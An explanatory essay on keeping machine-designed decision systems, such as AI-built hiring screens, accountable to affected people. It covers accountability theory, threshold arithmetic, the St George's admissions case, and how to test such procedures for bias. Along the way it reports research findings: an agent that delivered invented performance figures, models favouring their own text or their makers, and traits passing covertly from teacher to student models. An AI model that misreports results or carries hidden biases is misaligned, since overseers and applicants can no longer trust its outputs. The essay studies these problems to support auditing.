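# Keeping machine-designed decision systems accountable to the people they affect

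## What machine-designed decision systems are and what accountability requires of them

A machine-designed decision system uses a decision procedure that a machine produced or revised. The procedure is a rule, model or program that turns facts about a person into a score or a decision. Employers, lenders and public agencies use such procedures to decide about large numbers of people. For example, a hiring screen advances or rejects each application, and a credit model turns income and repayment history into a risk score. People used to write these procedures line by line. Now a learning algorithm often fits them to past cases, and an AI agent (a language model that can run code and act on the results over many steps) can write the whole program and later rewrite it.

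The generator is the machine that produces the procedure. The designers are the people and firms who set the generator's goal, data, labels and limits. They include the developer of any AI model the generator uses. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system to make decisions about people, and an affected person is anyone the system makes a decision about. One firm can be both designer and deployer, as when an employer tells an agent to build its screening tool.

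An applicant rejected under a rule that a manager wrote can, at least in principle, ask the manager the reason for it. When a machine designed the procedure, there may be no one who had a reason for the rule that rejected her. The designers still made choices, though, and those choices affect every case the procedure handles.

### Three origins of a decision procedure

Suppose a haulage firm advances every applicant who holds a heavy goods licence and has two years' driving experience. A manager wrote both conditions and can defend them, because the law requires the licence and the insurer charges more for new drivers. The reasons may be poor, but an applicant can argue with them.

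A learning algorithm works from past cases whose outcomes are known. It adjusts a formula until the predictions match those outcomes as closely as possible, and the deployer then applies the formula to new people. *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026) presents survey respondents with a hypothetical example. An employer, TechForYou, relies on its employees to assess applicants until a supplier uses collected data to develop an AI that predicts whether an applicant will succeed at the job. TechForYou then switches to the AI. In one version, the AI favours brunettes. A model can acquire this preference without anyone writing a rule about hair if brunettes did well in the past data. The supplier must choose how far to weaken the preference, because weakening it raises the chance that the AI reveals an applicant's criminal record. Respondents say which balance they would want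 as applicants.

Agents that write the procedure themselves are newer. Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026) tested two of them in *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?* The user supplies raw data and describes the task in ordinary language. The agent writes a candidate program, runs it, measures how well it predicts on held-back data, and revises it. When the search ends, the agent returns the best program it found, usually as a Python script.

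In the experiment's simplest request, a hypothetical dermatologist asked for a model to sort a set of skin-lesion images into malignant and benign. The request did not mention skin tone, though the dataset recorded it. One agent, AIDE, wrote programs that never read the skin-tone column. The other, Amazon's MLZero, used skin tone as a model input in about half of its programs. A patient might care a good deal whether the model classifying her lesion used her skin tone, but the request did not specify whether it should.

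That case is medical, but Richter and colleagues say researchers should test these agents with non-technical users such as doctors and human resources professionals. *FairAgent* (2025) presents a language-model system with an interface designed for such users, which prepares the data, looks for bias in it, and builds and tunes the model. In a simpler example from lending, *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when researchers asked ChatGPT to write functions that assess credit risk, an applicant's sex influenced the results, although it has no legitimate role there. The effect shrank markedly when the model could choose which attributes to use.

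Code written by an AI agent looks like a person's work. Anyone who reads Python can follow it line by line, and it may include comments that give reasons. But the agent generated those comments too, so readers should not treat them as a record of why a person chose a threshold. Readers are less likely to make this mistake with a fitted model, because a table of several thousand weights doesn't look like a person's reasoning.

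A system can also have more than one of these origins. Agents wrote the dermatology programs, which then fitted a model to images. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether language-model agents discriminate when they act, includes a case that is harder to classify. The prompt tells the model to act as an automated hiring screener and gives it a name and a profile. The model returns a decision on whether to advance the candidate and a score from 0 to 100. There is no separate screening function to inspect. The procedure consists of the fitted model and the instructions people wrote for it, and changing either one produces a new procedure.

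Machine-written software in general is now common. In September 2026, more than 40% of pull requests (proposals to merge a change into a project) on GitHub, the largest code repository, began with an AI agent's first draft, up from 17% in March, according to company figures in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). The figure measures activity, as EconoTimes points out, so it doesn't show whether the software is good or how much of it makes decisions about people. Agents' share was also far lower in some fields. In a sample of public repositories that GitHub sorted by industry, agents created fewer than 3% of pull requests in health care and in administrative and support services, according to @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026).

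### What accountability means

People use the word "accountability" for almost any quality they like in an institution, from openness to efficiency. Mark Bovens compares it to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a paper about the European Union, where critics complained of accountability deficits without a clear test for finding one. He defines accountability more narrowly, as a relationship between two parties. One of them, the actor, must explain its conduct to the other, the forum, and justify it. The forum can question the actor and judge what it did, and the actor may face consequences.

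The actor can be a person or an organisation. In hiring, it might be the employer, the firm that sold the tool, or an individual manager. Working out which of them must answer is a separate task, because design work divided among many people, and now an agent, can leave a gap in responsibility. The program is a poor candidate because, although it can print a justification on request, it has no obligation to provide one and faces no consequences if the justification is bad.

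Account-giving usually runs in stages. The actor first informs the forum about what it did, and after a failure it must also explain and justify its actions. This demands more than passing on whatever the machine reports about itself. Richter and colleagues found that a bug in AIDE had stopped many generated programs from running. Some runs ended without any working program, yet the agent still delivered a final report with invented performance figures. An employer who forwarded such a report would have passed on information of a sort without giving an account.

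Next the forum questions the actor about whether the information is adequate and whether the conduct was legitimate, and then it passes judgment. Scholars have disagreed about whether the definition should include the possibility of sanctions, and some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens includes it because the possibility of a sanction, even if none follows, distinguishes being held to account from providing information without commitment. He prefers the milder word "consequences" because ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anyone but may still be very effective at securing redress. Consequences can be formal, like a fine, or informal, like bad publicity, and a body other than the forum may impose them.

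That is a demanding test, and several respectable practices fail it:

- A firm that publishes the error rates of its screening tool is transparent. Bovens treats openness as a precondition of accountability, since it may give a forum its facts, but publication alone obliges nobody in particular to examine them.
- A firm that consults job seekers before it builds the tool practises participation. Consultation feeds views into a decision; it does not make the firm justify the decision afterwards.
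- A manager who can switch the tool off has control over it. Accountability is one form of control, and an off switch works without anyone explaining anything.

Accountability in this sense concerns what has already happened. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* makes the same point and quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who says the work involves establishing facts, assigning causality and responsibility, applying standards to conduct and to the reasons for it, and building the capacity to sanction. With a machine-designed system, even establishing the facts may be difficult. If an agent has rewritten the procedure since March, a firm that kept no copy of the old version cannot show in June which procedure it used to reject someone in March. Accountability also affects conduct beforehand because, as Bovens notes, actors who expect a hostile judgement adjust their policies.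 An employer who knows that applicants can demand an account therefore has a motive to test the tool before using it.

### When the forum is the affected person

A manager who asks why the screening tool dropped good candidates is well equipped to demand an account, because she commissioned the tool, can see its results across all applicants, and can replace it or the supplier. A regulator did not commission the tool but may have legal power to demand records, whereas the applicant has only a rejection email to work from.

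Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023) argue in *Accountability in artificial intelligence* that accountability often counterbalances an earlier act of delegation, in which a principal hands a task to someone who then acts on the principal's behalf. The principal is often also the forum, the party to whom the account is owed, but the two can differ, and then the principal typically sets the rules of the arrangement. For a hiring tool, the employer is the principal. The applicant delegated nothing to the supplier and had no say in the terms. Public benefits are a partial exception because citizens grant officials their authority, though that may be of little practical comfort to a claimant facing a refusal.

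Novelli and colleagues set three necessary conditions for accountability: the actor must recognise the forum's authority, the forum must be able to interrogate the actor, and the forum's monitoring must limit the actor's power. A manager's position meets all three, but someone has to create them for an applicant. The obligation to answer her must come from a law, a contract or a commitment that the employer cannot drop when it becomes awkward. Otherwise she gets what the political scientist Richard Mulgan, whom they quote, calls "grace-and-favor" reporting. She also has to be told that an automated procedure contributed to the decision, or she will not know to ask about it.

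A good explanation also depends on its audience. Bovens observes that different forums want different information and apply different criteria, so an actor can satisfy some and fail others. A manager wants to know whether the tool finds capable staff at a tolerable cost. A regulator may want each group's results. The applicant wants to know what happened in her case and whether it was right. A tool that treats groups evenly on average can still misread her employment dates. But she cannot detect a pattern across thousands of applications from her one rejection, so a system that answered only to individuals could discriminate for years without any of them being able to show it. Accountability to affected people therefore requires a forum that examines overall results as well as a way to review individual cases.

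This kind of accountability is weakest in judgement and consequences. Bovens discusses the public reports and citizen panels through which agencies answer to their clients. He doubts that all of them qualify as accountability, because they often lack the power to judge and to sanction, and because the agency may have no clearly defined body to report to. Applicants are in a similar position, since they are scattered, most never meet, and none can fine an employer. They can, however, rely on a more powerful third party, much as an ombudsman depends on parliament to put pressure on a minister. A court, a regulator or an independent reviewer can impose the consequences that applicants cannot. A third party also helps with contestation (challenging a decision as wrong after it is made, to have it reversed), because neither the employer nor the applicant is a neutral judge of the decision.

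An employer might object that it already answers to courts and its own board, and that it cannot owe an individual hearing to everyone it turns down. Such hearings would be a real burden where a post draws thousands of applications. Bovens's definition leaves open whether applicants ought to be a forum, which is a question of law and ethics. But an employer that claims to be accountable to them must provide what the definition requires, and a help address that nobody is obliged to answer falls short.

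### A two-job example and the order of the tasks

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the procedure selects. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

The following case is hypothetical. A firm tells an agent to build a screening function for two jobs. The firm is a designer and also the deployer, the agent is the generator, and the function is the decision procedure. Applicants belong to group A or group B, and the function produces these results:

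| | Applicants from group A | Selected from group A | Applicants from group B | Selected from group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 190 |
| Job 2 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 290 |

Whoever has to hold this firm accountable to its applicants should first trace the values in the function back to the people who set the goal, chose the data and wrote the instructions. They should then test the function before the firm uses it to decide about anyone, and measure how many decisions and employers depend on the same procedure. Next, they should assign each later duty to a named party. That party has to explain decisions to the people they concern and hear challenges from those who think a decision is wrong. People must oversee the system at points where they can still change the outcome, and outsiders must audit its results. Finally, whoever is responsible should control changes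 to the function, because an agent that revises it can undo all the earlier work.

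## How designers' values enter a procedure they did not write

A machine produces a decision procedure by searching for one. People choose the class of procedures it may try, a set of past cases, a label that records how each case turned out, and a metric that reduces a procedure's errors to a single number. The machine tries procedures from the class and returns the one that does best on the metric. A threshold then turns that procedure's scores into decisions, so applicants who score above it advance.

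When a haulage firm searches for a screening rule this way, the people who set up the search decide what "best" means, even though nobody has to write a line about licences or career gaps. A learning algorithm has no other standard. A language model also has tendencies from its training, which its developer shaped and the firm may know nothing about.

### The choices that define the search

| Choice | Who usually makes it | The value judgement it contains |
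|---|---|---|
| Class of procedures | The supplier's engineers, or the agent if nobody restricts it | How much accuracy to give up for a rule that people can read |
| Metric | The engineers or the agent | Which errors count, and how heavily |
| Data | The deployer and the supplier | Whose past is a fair guide to other people's future |
| Labels | The deployer, often on the supplier's advice | What a good employee or borrower is |
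| Features (the facts the procedure may use) | The engineers or the agent | Which facts about a person are fair grounds for a decision |
| Threshold | The deployer, or a software default | How to trade wrong rejections against wrong advances |
| Written instructions | Whoever writes the request or prompt | What to insist on and what to leave open |
| Underlying AI model | The supplier or deployer selects it; its developer trained it | Whose training choices to accept |

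Some of the designers' choices look technical, such as maximising accuracy. If only 50 of 1,000 applicants would make good drivers, a procedure that rejects everyone is right about 950 of them, so a generator that maximises accuracy can reach 95% without accepting any good drivers. Accuracy also hides errors concentrated in a small group. If 40 of the 1,000 are deaf, a procedure that misjudges all 40 and nobody else still scores 96%. An engineer who picks accuracy has decided, probably without thinking about it, that it doesn't matter who bears the errors.

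The label has a larger effect, because it defines the success that the search optimizes for. The firm could count a past driver as a success for staying two years, having no accidents, or getting a high rating from his supervisor. Length of stay counts against drivers who left because the depot gave them the worst shifts, and supervisor ratings reflect the supervisor's dislikes. The choice of data can also narrow the standard. Pymetrics, a hiring-assessment company, fitted models to its clients' current employees, so people whom a client had never hired had no influence on the standard.

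If designers allow only short points tables, applicants can read the procedure, but it can't treat a career gap differently when someone spent it caring for a parent. When the written instructions don't cover something, the agent chooses how to handle it. For example, the two agents that Richter and colleagues tested handled skin tone differently because the request didn't mention it.

Choosing an underlying AI model means accepting many earlier choices. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) lists the model's architecture, the selection of its training data, and later interventions such as system prompts (standing instructions that come before the user's request) and training on human feedback. Any of these can give the model a particular outlook, deliberately or by accident.

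### Working out a threshold

Suppose a score is a sound estimate of the probability, p, that a candidate would do the job well. Of candidates who score 0.7, about 70% would succeed. Let F be the cost of advancing a bad candidate and M the cost of missing a good one. Advancing the candidate carries an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and rejecting her carries p × M. Advancing is the cheaper option when

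p > F / (F + M).

If advancing a bad candidate counts three times as much as missing a good one, the cut-off is 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. If the two errors count equally, it is 0.5. A candidate with a score of 0.6 therefore advances under equal weighting but is rejected under the three-to-one weighting, even though the model and the evidence about her are the same. Under the three-to-one weighting, advancing her has an expected loss of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, compared with 0.6 for rejecting her.

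There are good reasons to treat the errors unequally. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, point out that a wrong rejection at the first screening permanently removes a qualified person, whereas a wrong advance uses up scarce interview time and worsens the eventual match. But the calculation doesn't specify whose losses F and M include. A firm that counts only its own losses leaves out the applicant's loss of a job she could have done. If missing a qualified candidate means a loss of 1 for the firm and 2 for her, including her loss raises M from 1 to 3 and lowers the cut-off from 0.75 to 0.5.

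Many employers never discuss how bad each kind of error is. They have 40 interview slots and take the top 40 candidates. That policy still implies a weighting, because a cut-off of t corresponds to an F/M ratio of t / (1 − t). If the fortieth candidate scores 0.9, the firm is acting as though a wasted interview were nine times as bad as a missed good candidate. Other firms keep the default cut-off, which is 0.5 in common machine-learning libraries and gives the two errors equal weight without anyone having argued for it.

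The arithmetic also relies on p being sound, which is doubtful when a language model supplies it. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked 16 models for the probability that a venture or plan would succeed and, separately, that it would fail. The two answers should add up to one. Fourteen models were biased towards optimism, and only Anthropic's most advanced models were biased towards pessimism. They also compared eleven models before and after post-training, the stage in which a developer turns a raw model into an assistant, and found that post-training determined the direction of the bias and moved different model families in opposite directions. If that bias carries over to job candidates, the same cut-off of 0.75 is stricter with one developer's model than with another's.

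### St George's Hospital Medical School

A case that predates machine learning in hiring shows how a label can carry discrimination into a procedure. In the 1970s Dr Franglen, who worked at St George's Hospital Medical School in London, developed a program for the first sift of applications. According to *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, the aims were to reduce the work of selection and to remove inconsistencies in how staff did it. Franglen analysed how staff made their choices and modified the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the computer was doing all the initial selection.

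The application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. An applicant could lose 15 points for having a non-European name, and women lost three points on average, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin.

According to the editorial, the program introduced no new bias and only reflected bias already in the system. That is broadly right, although with a correlation of 90–95%, the program could have treated some groups better or worse than the panel did. IEEE Spectrum reports that Franglen defended the rules by saying they came from data on past admissions and would have only a marginal effect. In both accounts, the problem lies in how success was measured. Franglen judged the program by its agreement with the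 panel, so wherever the panel had marked down women or people with foreign names, the program counted as accurate if it did the same. A learning algorithm given the same forms and the same target would probably find the same pattern, but would spread it across many weights instead of stating a penalty in points.

The hand-written program had an advantage in principle, because someone could open it and read the deduction, but it took years for this to help anyone. Many of the staff involved did not know what the program contained, and those who did failed to report the bias. Two senior lecturers, Dr Burke and Dr Collier, took the matter to the Commission for Racial Equality in December 1986. Collier recalls in *a racist episode a necessary reminder* (2020) that colleagues ostracised him and told him he had forfeited any chance of a professorship. The commission published its report on 25 February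 1988, and the school accepted the findings and revised its procedures, as a minister told Parliament (Hansard, *St. George's Medical School*). The school made offers to three applicants it had earlier turned down.

The school's intake gave little sign of a problem. About 12% of its students had non-European names, against 5% at the Westminster Medical School, and its record was better than that of most London medical schools. Such a figure is hard to interpret without the proportion among applicants, which nobody could calculate because the form did not collect the data needed.

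### Whether procedures contain values

Philosophers disagree about how to describe what happened at St George's, and they disagree more when no person wrote the rule. In *Bias in Computer Systems*, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum (1996) call a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others, whether or not anyone intended it. They sort bias into three kinds by its source. Pre-existing bias comes from institutions and attitudes that existed before the system, as at St George's. Technical bias comes from the limits and quirks of the technology. Emergent bias appears only in use, when users or circumstances differ from those the designers had in mind.

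All three kinds of bias occur in machine-designed systems. Technical bias can arise when a model compares two texts and picks the better one. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, analysed stored results from such comparisons and found that in one run GPT-3.5 chose the second-listed film summary about nine times in ten. Llama 3.1 70B, judging another model's product descriptions, chose the first-listed text 92% of the time. An employer who used either model to compare applicants in pairs would decide partly by the order in which they were listed.

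The categories are harder to apply when an agent has written the program. A penalty for career gaps might come from the employer's past decisions, from the language model's training text, or from a chance change during the search that raised the score. Each origin calls for a different remedy, but the finished code may look the same in every case.

In *Embedding Values in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, Ibo van de Poel (2020) distinguishes the values designers intend from those a system embodies. On his account, a system embodies a value if people designed it for that value and its design can promote it. Consistency at St George's meets both conditions, since staff wanted it and the program gave identical forms identical scores. Racial discrimination fits less easily, because the program produced it but the stated aim was to copy the panel. A strict reading of van de Poel would class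 the discrimination as an effect of the design, not a value the program embodied. That seems too lenient, since the program had a 15-point deduction written into it.

His account is more useful on how systems change. He argues that systems that adapt can lose values that designers built into them, so people must keep monitoring and redesigning them after release. Suppose a firm tells an agent to ignore career gaps, and the first program the agent writes does so. Months later, the agent revises the program to improve its accuracy and adds a feature for the time since the last job ended. The program now takes career gaps into account, even though the firm still wants them ignored.

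Others deny that artefacts have values. In *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"* (2014), Joseph Pitt argues that values belong to people and that a thing does nothing until someone uses it. AI companies make similar claims. Finke and Casper's *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) quotes a DeepSeek document: "The technology itself is neutral; risks arise from its practical application." St George's even offers some support for this view, because a program that copied the panel closely would have been a good tool for proving that the panel discriminated, with the same deduction as evidence.

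But even an unprejudiced head of admissions who used the program to choose students would have taken 15 points off for a foreign name, and examining her purposes would not have revealed the problem. Pitt can reply that the values were Franglen's and the panel's, but a rule found by a generator may not reflect the values of any such people. Pitt would then have to say that the procedure has a harmful effect but expresses no one's values, and someone would still have to answer for failing to examine it. Both sides can therefore agree that people must answer for what a procedure does. The neutral view misleads mainly when a firm takes it as a reason to inspect only how it uses a tool.

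To trace responsibility, it helps to ask whether anyone chose the value. Managers who set a cut-off of 0.75 after discussing costs made a choice they can defend, while somebody who kept the 0.5 that came with the software accepted a default. Other patterns were never written into an instruction, set as a default or discussed in a meeting. An investigator can look for a record of the decision, then change one setting and rerun the search to see whether the pattern disappears. If it does, that setting helped produce the pattern, whether or not the designers intended it.

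### A preference for machine-written résumés

Applicants now use language models to write their résumés, and employers use language models to screen them. Xu, Li and Jiang tested whether a screening model favours text that it wrote itself, a tendency that no employer is likely to have asked for.

The study used 2,245 résumés from 24 occupations, all written by job seekers before language models were in wide use. For each one, a model used the rest of the résumé to write a new opening summary of typical human length. The rest of the résumé stayed the same. The same model then compared its summary with the human one, shown in random order, and picked the stronger. Both summaries described the same person with the same history, so they could differ only in wording.

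Models write fluently, though, so they might prefer their own text because it is better written. Xu and colleagues therefore estimated the preference again with statistical controls for length, tone, grammar and closeness to the rest of the résumé. They measured it as the probability of choosing the model's own text minus the probability of choosing the other. For the larger models, the gap was still between 67 and 82 percentage points. GPT-4o, at 82, chose its own summary about 91 times in 100. Smaller models showed weaker effects, with a gap of 28 points for Mistral-7B and none for the smallest Llama model. The researchers also hired 18 people to judge samples of the pairs without knowing who had written each summary. The three models tested this way consistently chose their own summaries even when the judges thought the human ones were better. The preference was weaker but still present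 when the models had only polished an applicant's existing summary.

To estimate how this would affect applicants, they simulated shortlists. Five people each appeared twice in a pool, once with a human-written summary and once with a summary by the evaluating model, and the model picked four of the ten résumés. Across occupations, résumés with the model's own summary were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted. The gap was widest in business occupations such as sales and accounting. Résumés in a real pool come from different people with different histories, which may dilute the effect of wording, so these figures are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

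Two inexpensive changes reduced the preference:

| | GPT-4o | LLaMA 3.3-70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap before any change | 82 | 79 | 72 |
| After an instruction to ignore who wrote the text | 61 | 30 | 60 |
| After a majority vote with two small models | 30 | 23 | 29 |

The vote works better, but two of its three members are very small models that may judge summaries poorly. Before adopting the panel, an employer would want to check that it can still tell a strong candidate from a weak one.

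It is less clear whether the models favour their own prose or machine prose in general. In Xu and colleagues' comparisons between models, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over those of both rivals, by 12 and 15.5 points with the controls, while GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek-V3's over its own. None of these preferences was statistically significant when measured against the human judges.

Żatuchin suggests that models share similar preferences rather than each favouring its own text. He re-analysed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five models chose between human and machine descriptions of products, research papers and films, with every model judging text from all five. In 21,828 valid trials, models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than the general pattern predicted, a difference that chance could explain. The test would very probably have detected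 a gap of five points but could have missed one of three or less. Every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, whereas human judges did so 36% of the time. Żatuchin works alone and partly for a company, Rankfor.AI, and his data contain no résumés, but his explanation fits the mixed results between rival models in the hiring study.

Whether a panel of models from different developers would help depends on which explanation is right. If each model favours its own prose, the panel would help, because applicants currently gain by guessing which model the employer uses. If models also favour each other's prose, the panel would leave much of the bias in place, and applicants who write their own résumés would lose out. In Friedman and Nissenbaum's terms, this bias is emergent because it arose only when applicants began to use the same kind of tool as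 employers.

### The outlook of the model's developer

An employer that builds its applicant screen on a commercial model may also adopt some of the developer's outlook. Buyl and colleagues asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, then had each model rate how favourable its own description was. The descriptions came from ordinary requests for information, which avoids the erratic answers that models give to political questionnaires. Ratings varied with the language of the request and the region where the model was made. Western models, for instance, were relatively favourable to figures associated with minority groups, equality and human rights. American models also differed among themselves. These are correlations, and a model could match its developer's region simply because the developer trained it on more text from there.

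In 2026 Finke and Casper tested a narrower form of loyalty. They registered their plan in advance, gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies, and compared how each model discussed its own maker's troubles with how it discussed those of the other companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI treated their makers more leniently. The researchers found no evidence of this in models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. On a scale where 1 would mean complete favouritism in every answer, xAI's models scored 0.15. A reader would not notice such a lean in a single answer, and detecting it took a large statistical comparison. Finke and Casper leave open whether developers caused the favouritism deliberately, accidentally or not at all.

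Another experiment only partly supports this result. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely the AI boom was to collapse, and varied only the company in which the user was thinking of investing. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, their developer. GPT models leaned neither way, and Gemini models leaned slightly against Google. OpenAI's models favoured their maker in one study but not in the other, so a result on one task does not reliably predict the result on another. The researchers also warn against ranking developers on these tests, because they developed most of the tests by trying them on Claude first.

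In a grading experiment that comes closer to selection, Betley and colleagues gave coding agents a file of answers and asked them to pick the best of four for each question. One model had written all the answers, but the file attributed them at random to different models. The agents favored answers attributed to more capable models and, less strongly and less consistently, to models from their own developer. Asking the agents to load only the data appropriate for a fair assessment removed these preferences in Anthropic's agent but not in OpenAI's. Telling them to load only the question and answer columns removed the preferences in both. A designer does better to withhold a fact that should not count, because asking the model to be fair about it may not work.

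Developers can pass on a bias they do not share. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that training models towards human preferences may itself spread bias, because the people who supply the preferences have implicit biases. It cites tests in which several widely used models assigned speakers to lower-status jobs when the same content appeared in African American English instead of Standard American English.

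### Traits that pass from one model to another

Suppliers often train a small, cheap model (the student) on the output of a larger one (the teacher), which adds another set of designers to trace. Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a student could acquire a teacher's trait from data unrelated to that trait, an effect they call subliminal learning. In a typical test, researchers instruct the teacher to love a certain animal and have it generate sequences of numbers. They remove everything except the numbers, train the student on them, and ask the student for its favourite animal.

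van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the test and extended it to people. In one case a student of the Qwen model family named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, against 0.06% for a student whose teacher had no such instruction. Preferences for politicians passed on more strongly than preferences for animals. A third model, Ministral, showed almost no effect.

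The trait can also persist beyond the first student. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, trained a model to favour owls, then trained a chain of ten students, each on numbers its predecessor produced. The original models mentioned owls in every test answer, the first students in 55.6% and the tenth in 21.1%. When the researchers removed the standard system prompt, the tenth students never mentioned owls, but measurements of their internal activity still showed a shift in the owl direction, which a test of behaviour alone would have missed.

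There is good evidence that the effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it vanished when they retrained all of a student's weights. It appeared only with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves computing resources by training a small addition to the model and leaving the original weights unchanged. The effect also depended on context. One student mentioned wolves in about half its answers under the system prompt used in training, but in about 13% without it, close to the untrained model's 8.9%. These results limit the finding, but it could still apply to hiring tools, because low-rank training is common and a deployed tool may well keep the prompt it was trained with.

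These experiments suggest that removing every mention of sex or race from a teacher model's output may not remove the teacher's bias, though none of them passed on a preference about job applicants. Even careful rewording may not remove it. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), two of five traits passed strongly through paraphrases that kept the original meaning, though the teacher and the student were the same model. A supplier that trains a screening model on a larger model's output should therefore record which model was the teacher and how the training ran, and test the student directly. The test has to cover more than the teacher's known traits, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student can pick up a related trait more strongly than the one the teacher had.

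## Testing a machine-written procedure before use

Someone who receives a finished screening function often can't tell which designer's choice, or which trait of the underlying model, produced a given line. She can still find out how the function treats applicants, and it is better to do so before the first real decision. A test before use has five steps:

1. Read the code for protected attributes, such as sex, race and age, and for proxies, which are facts that correlate with them.
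2. Run paired tests, which change one attribute of an application, hold the rest fixed and compare the results.
3. Have the generator write the procedure many times, because the same request can produce a sound function on one run and a biased one on the next.
4. Compare the procedure with one that an expert built, using data the agent never saw.
5. Rerun the procedure independently to check the figures in the agent's own report.

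### Reading the code

Before opening the file, the tester should list the facts that the job requires. For the haulage firm's drivers, these might be a heavy goods licence and two years' experience. She then treats every other fact as off limits unless someone can justify using it. Rabbi, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code*, built an automated reviewer on this rule. They explain that it should lean towards exclusion because a function that lacks a fact it needs will visibly perform badly, so someone will repair it, whereas one that wrongly uses an applicant's religion can pass every ordinary software test.

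Some violations are easy to spot. In one example, a function that selects journalists requires a journalism degree and excludes anyone transgender. But a model's stated intentions are a poor guide to what its code does. *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that wrote code to score applicants to a course for computer teachers. Its reasoning beforehand included a warning to be cautious about bias, but the code added a point for being male or for belonging to a minority. The tester should therefore read the conditions that change a score and ignore the prose around them.

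Proxies are harder to find by reading. The year someone left school reveals her age, and a career gap may be a clue to her sex, but both look like ordinary facts about a candidate. Sun and colleagues' automatic check counts only rules that explicitly treat groups differently, so they call the bias rates they report conservative. A fitted model may have little to read beyond its list of inputs, so the later steps matter more.

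### Running paired tests

To put a paired test in symbols, write f for the function, x for the facts about the applicant that stay fixed, and a and a′ for two values of the attribute, such as male and female. The function fails for that applicant if

f(x, a) ≠ f(x, a′).

The two versions differ only in the attribute, so the attribute must have caused the difference in results. This inference holds for a function that always returns the same result for the same input. But a language model prompted to act as a screener may give different results from run to run, so the tester has to submit each version several times and compare the averages.

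*Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* applied the method to whole files of records. For each person, the researchers replaced the attribute with every other value it could take, then counted the people whose result changed. They classed a function as biased if more than 10% of people were affected. They chose 10% as a compromise between the 20% disparity in US guidance on employee selection and the few per cent that engineers often dismiss as noise. They acknowledge that no theory determines the right threshold.

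An employer should be stricter about an attribute that must play no part in the decision. Suppose that swapping sex changes 60 results out of 1,000, or 6%. The function passes the 10% rule, yet 60 applicants would have received a different answer if they had been of the other sex. Because the function is fixed, noise can't explain this. Rabbi and colleagues used the stricter rule and counted a function as biased if any result was inconsistent, so their rates can't be compared directly with those of the other study.

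The choice of test cases also matters. A penalty for women over 55 will appear only if the test file contains applicants over 55. Changing an applicant's age to 19 while leaving him twenty years of driving experience creates an impossible record, which the function may reject for that reason.

Paired tests also miss proxies unless the tester swaps the proxy itself. The admissions program at St George's had no field for race, so a tester could not have swapped it, but changing the surname would have exposed the 15-point deduction. To find proxies that nobody suspects, the tester can run the function on past applications and compare the groups' selection rates, as an auditor later does with real outcomes. In the two-job example, this comparison would have revealed group B's lower rate in Job 1 even if nobody knew which line caused it.

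One reason not to let the agent write these tests is that it may fill them with the same assumptions that shaped its code. In *FairCoder*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked 11 models to write both scoring functions and the small test cases that programmers use to check functions. Most of the models produced more biased output in the test cases than in the scoring functions. For instance, when asked for an example of a person at high risk of HIV, the models often made up a Black man.

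### How many times to generate

The steps so far test one function. The employer may need another next month, for a new job or because the data changed, and the generator may write it differently. Running the generator repeatedly and testing each function shows whether it usually writes functions that pass or whether the first one passed by chance.

If a share q of the functions it writes are biased, and the runs are independent, the probability that n runs include at least one biased function is

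1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If the failure rate q is one in ten, the chance of seeing at least one failure in 20 runs is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If all n runs are clean, the highest failure rate still plausible at the 95% level is the q for which (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05. For 30 clean runs, that is 9.5%, a rate at which 30 clean runs in a row would still happen about one time in twenty.

| Runs | Chance of at least one biased function if 1 in 10 is biased | The same if 1 in 100 is biased | Highest plausible rate if every run is clean |
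|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 52% | 7% | 35% |
| 20 | 88% | 18% | 14% |
| 30 | 96% | 26% | 9.5% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% | 3% |
| 300 | over 99.9% | 95% | 1% |

Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives nearly the same bound once there are 30 or more.

The figures in the table apply only if the test catches every biased function. If it misses half of them, perhaps because they rely on proxies, 20 runs have only a 64% chance of revealing a one-in-ten problem, and after 30 clean runs the true rate of biased functions could still be 19%.

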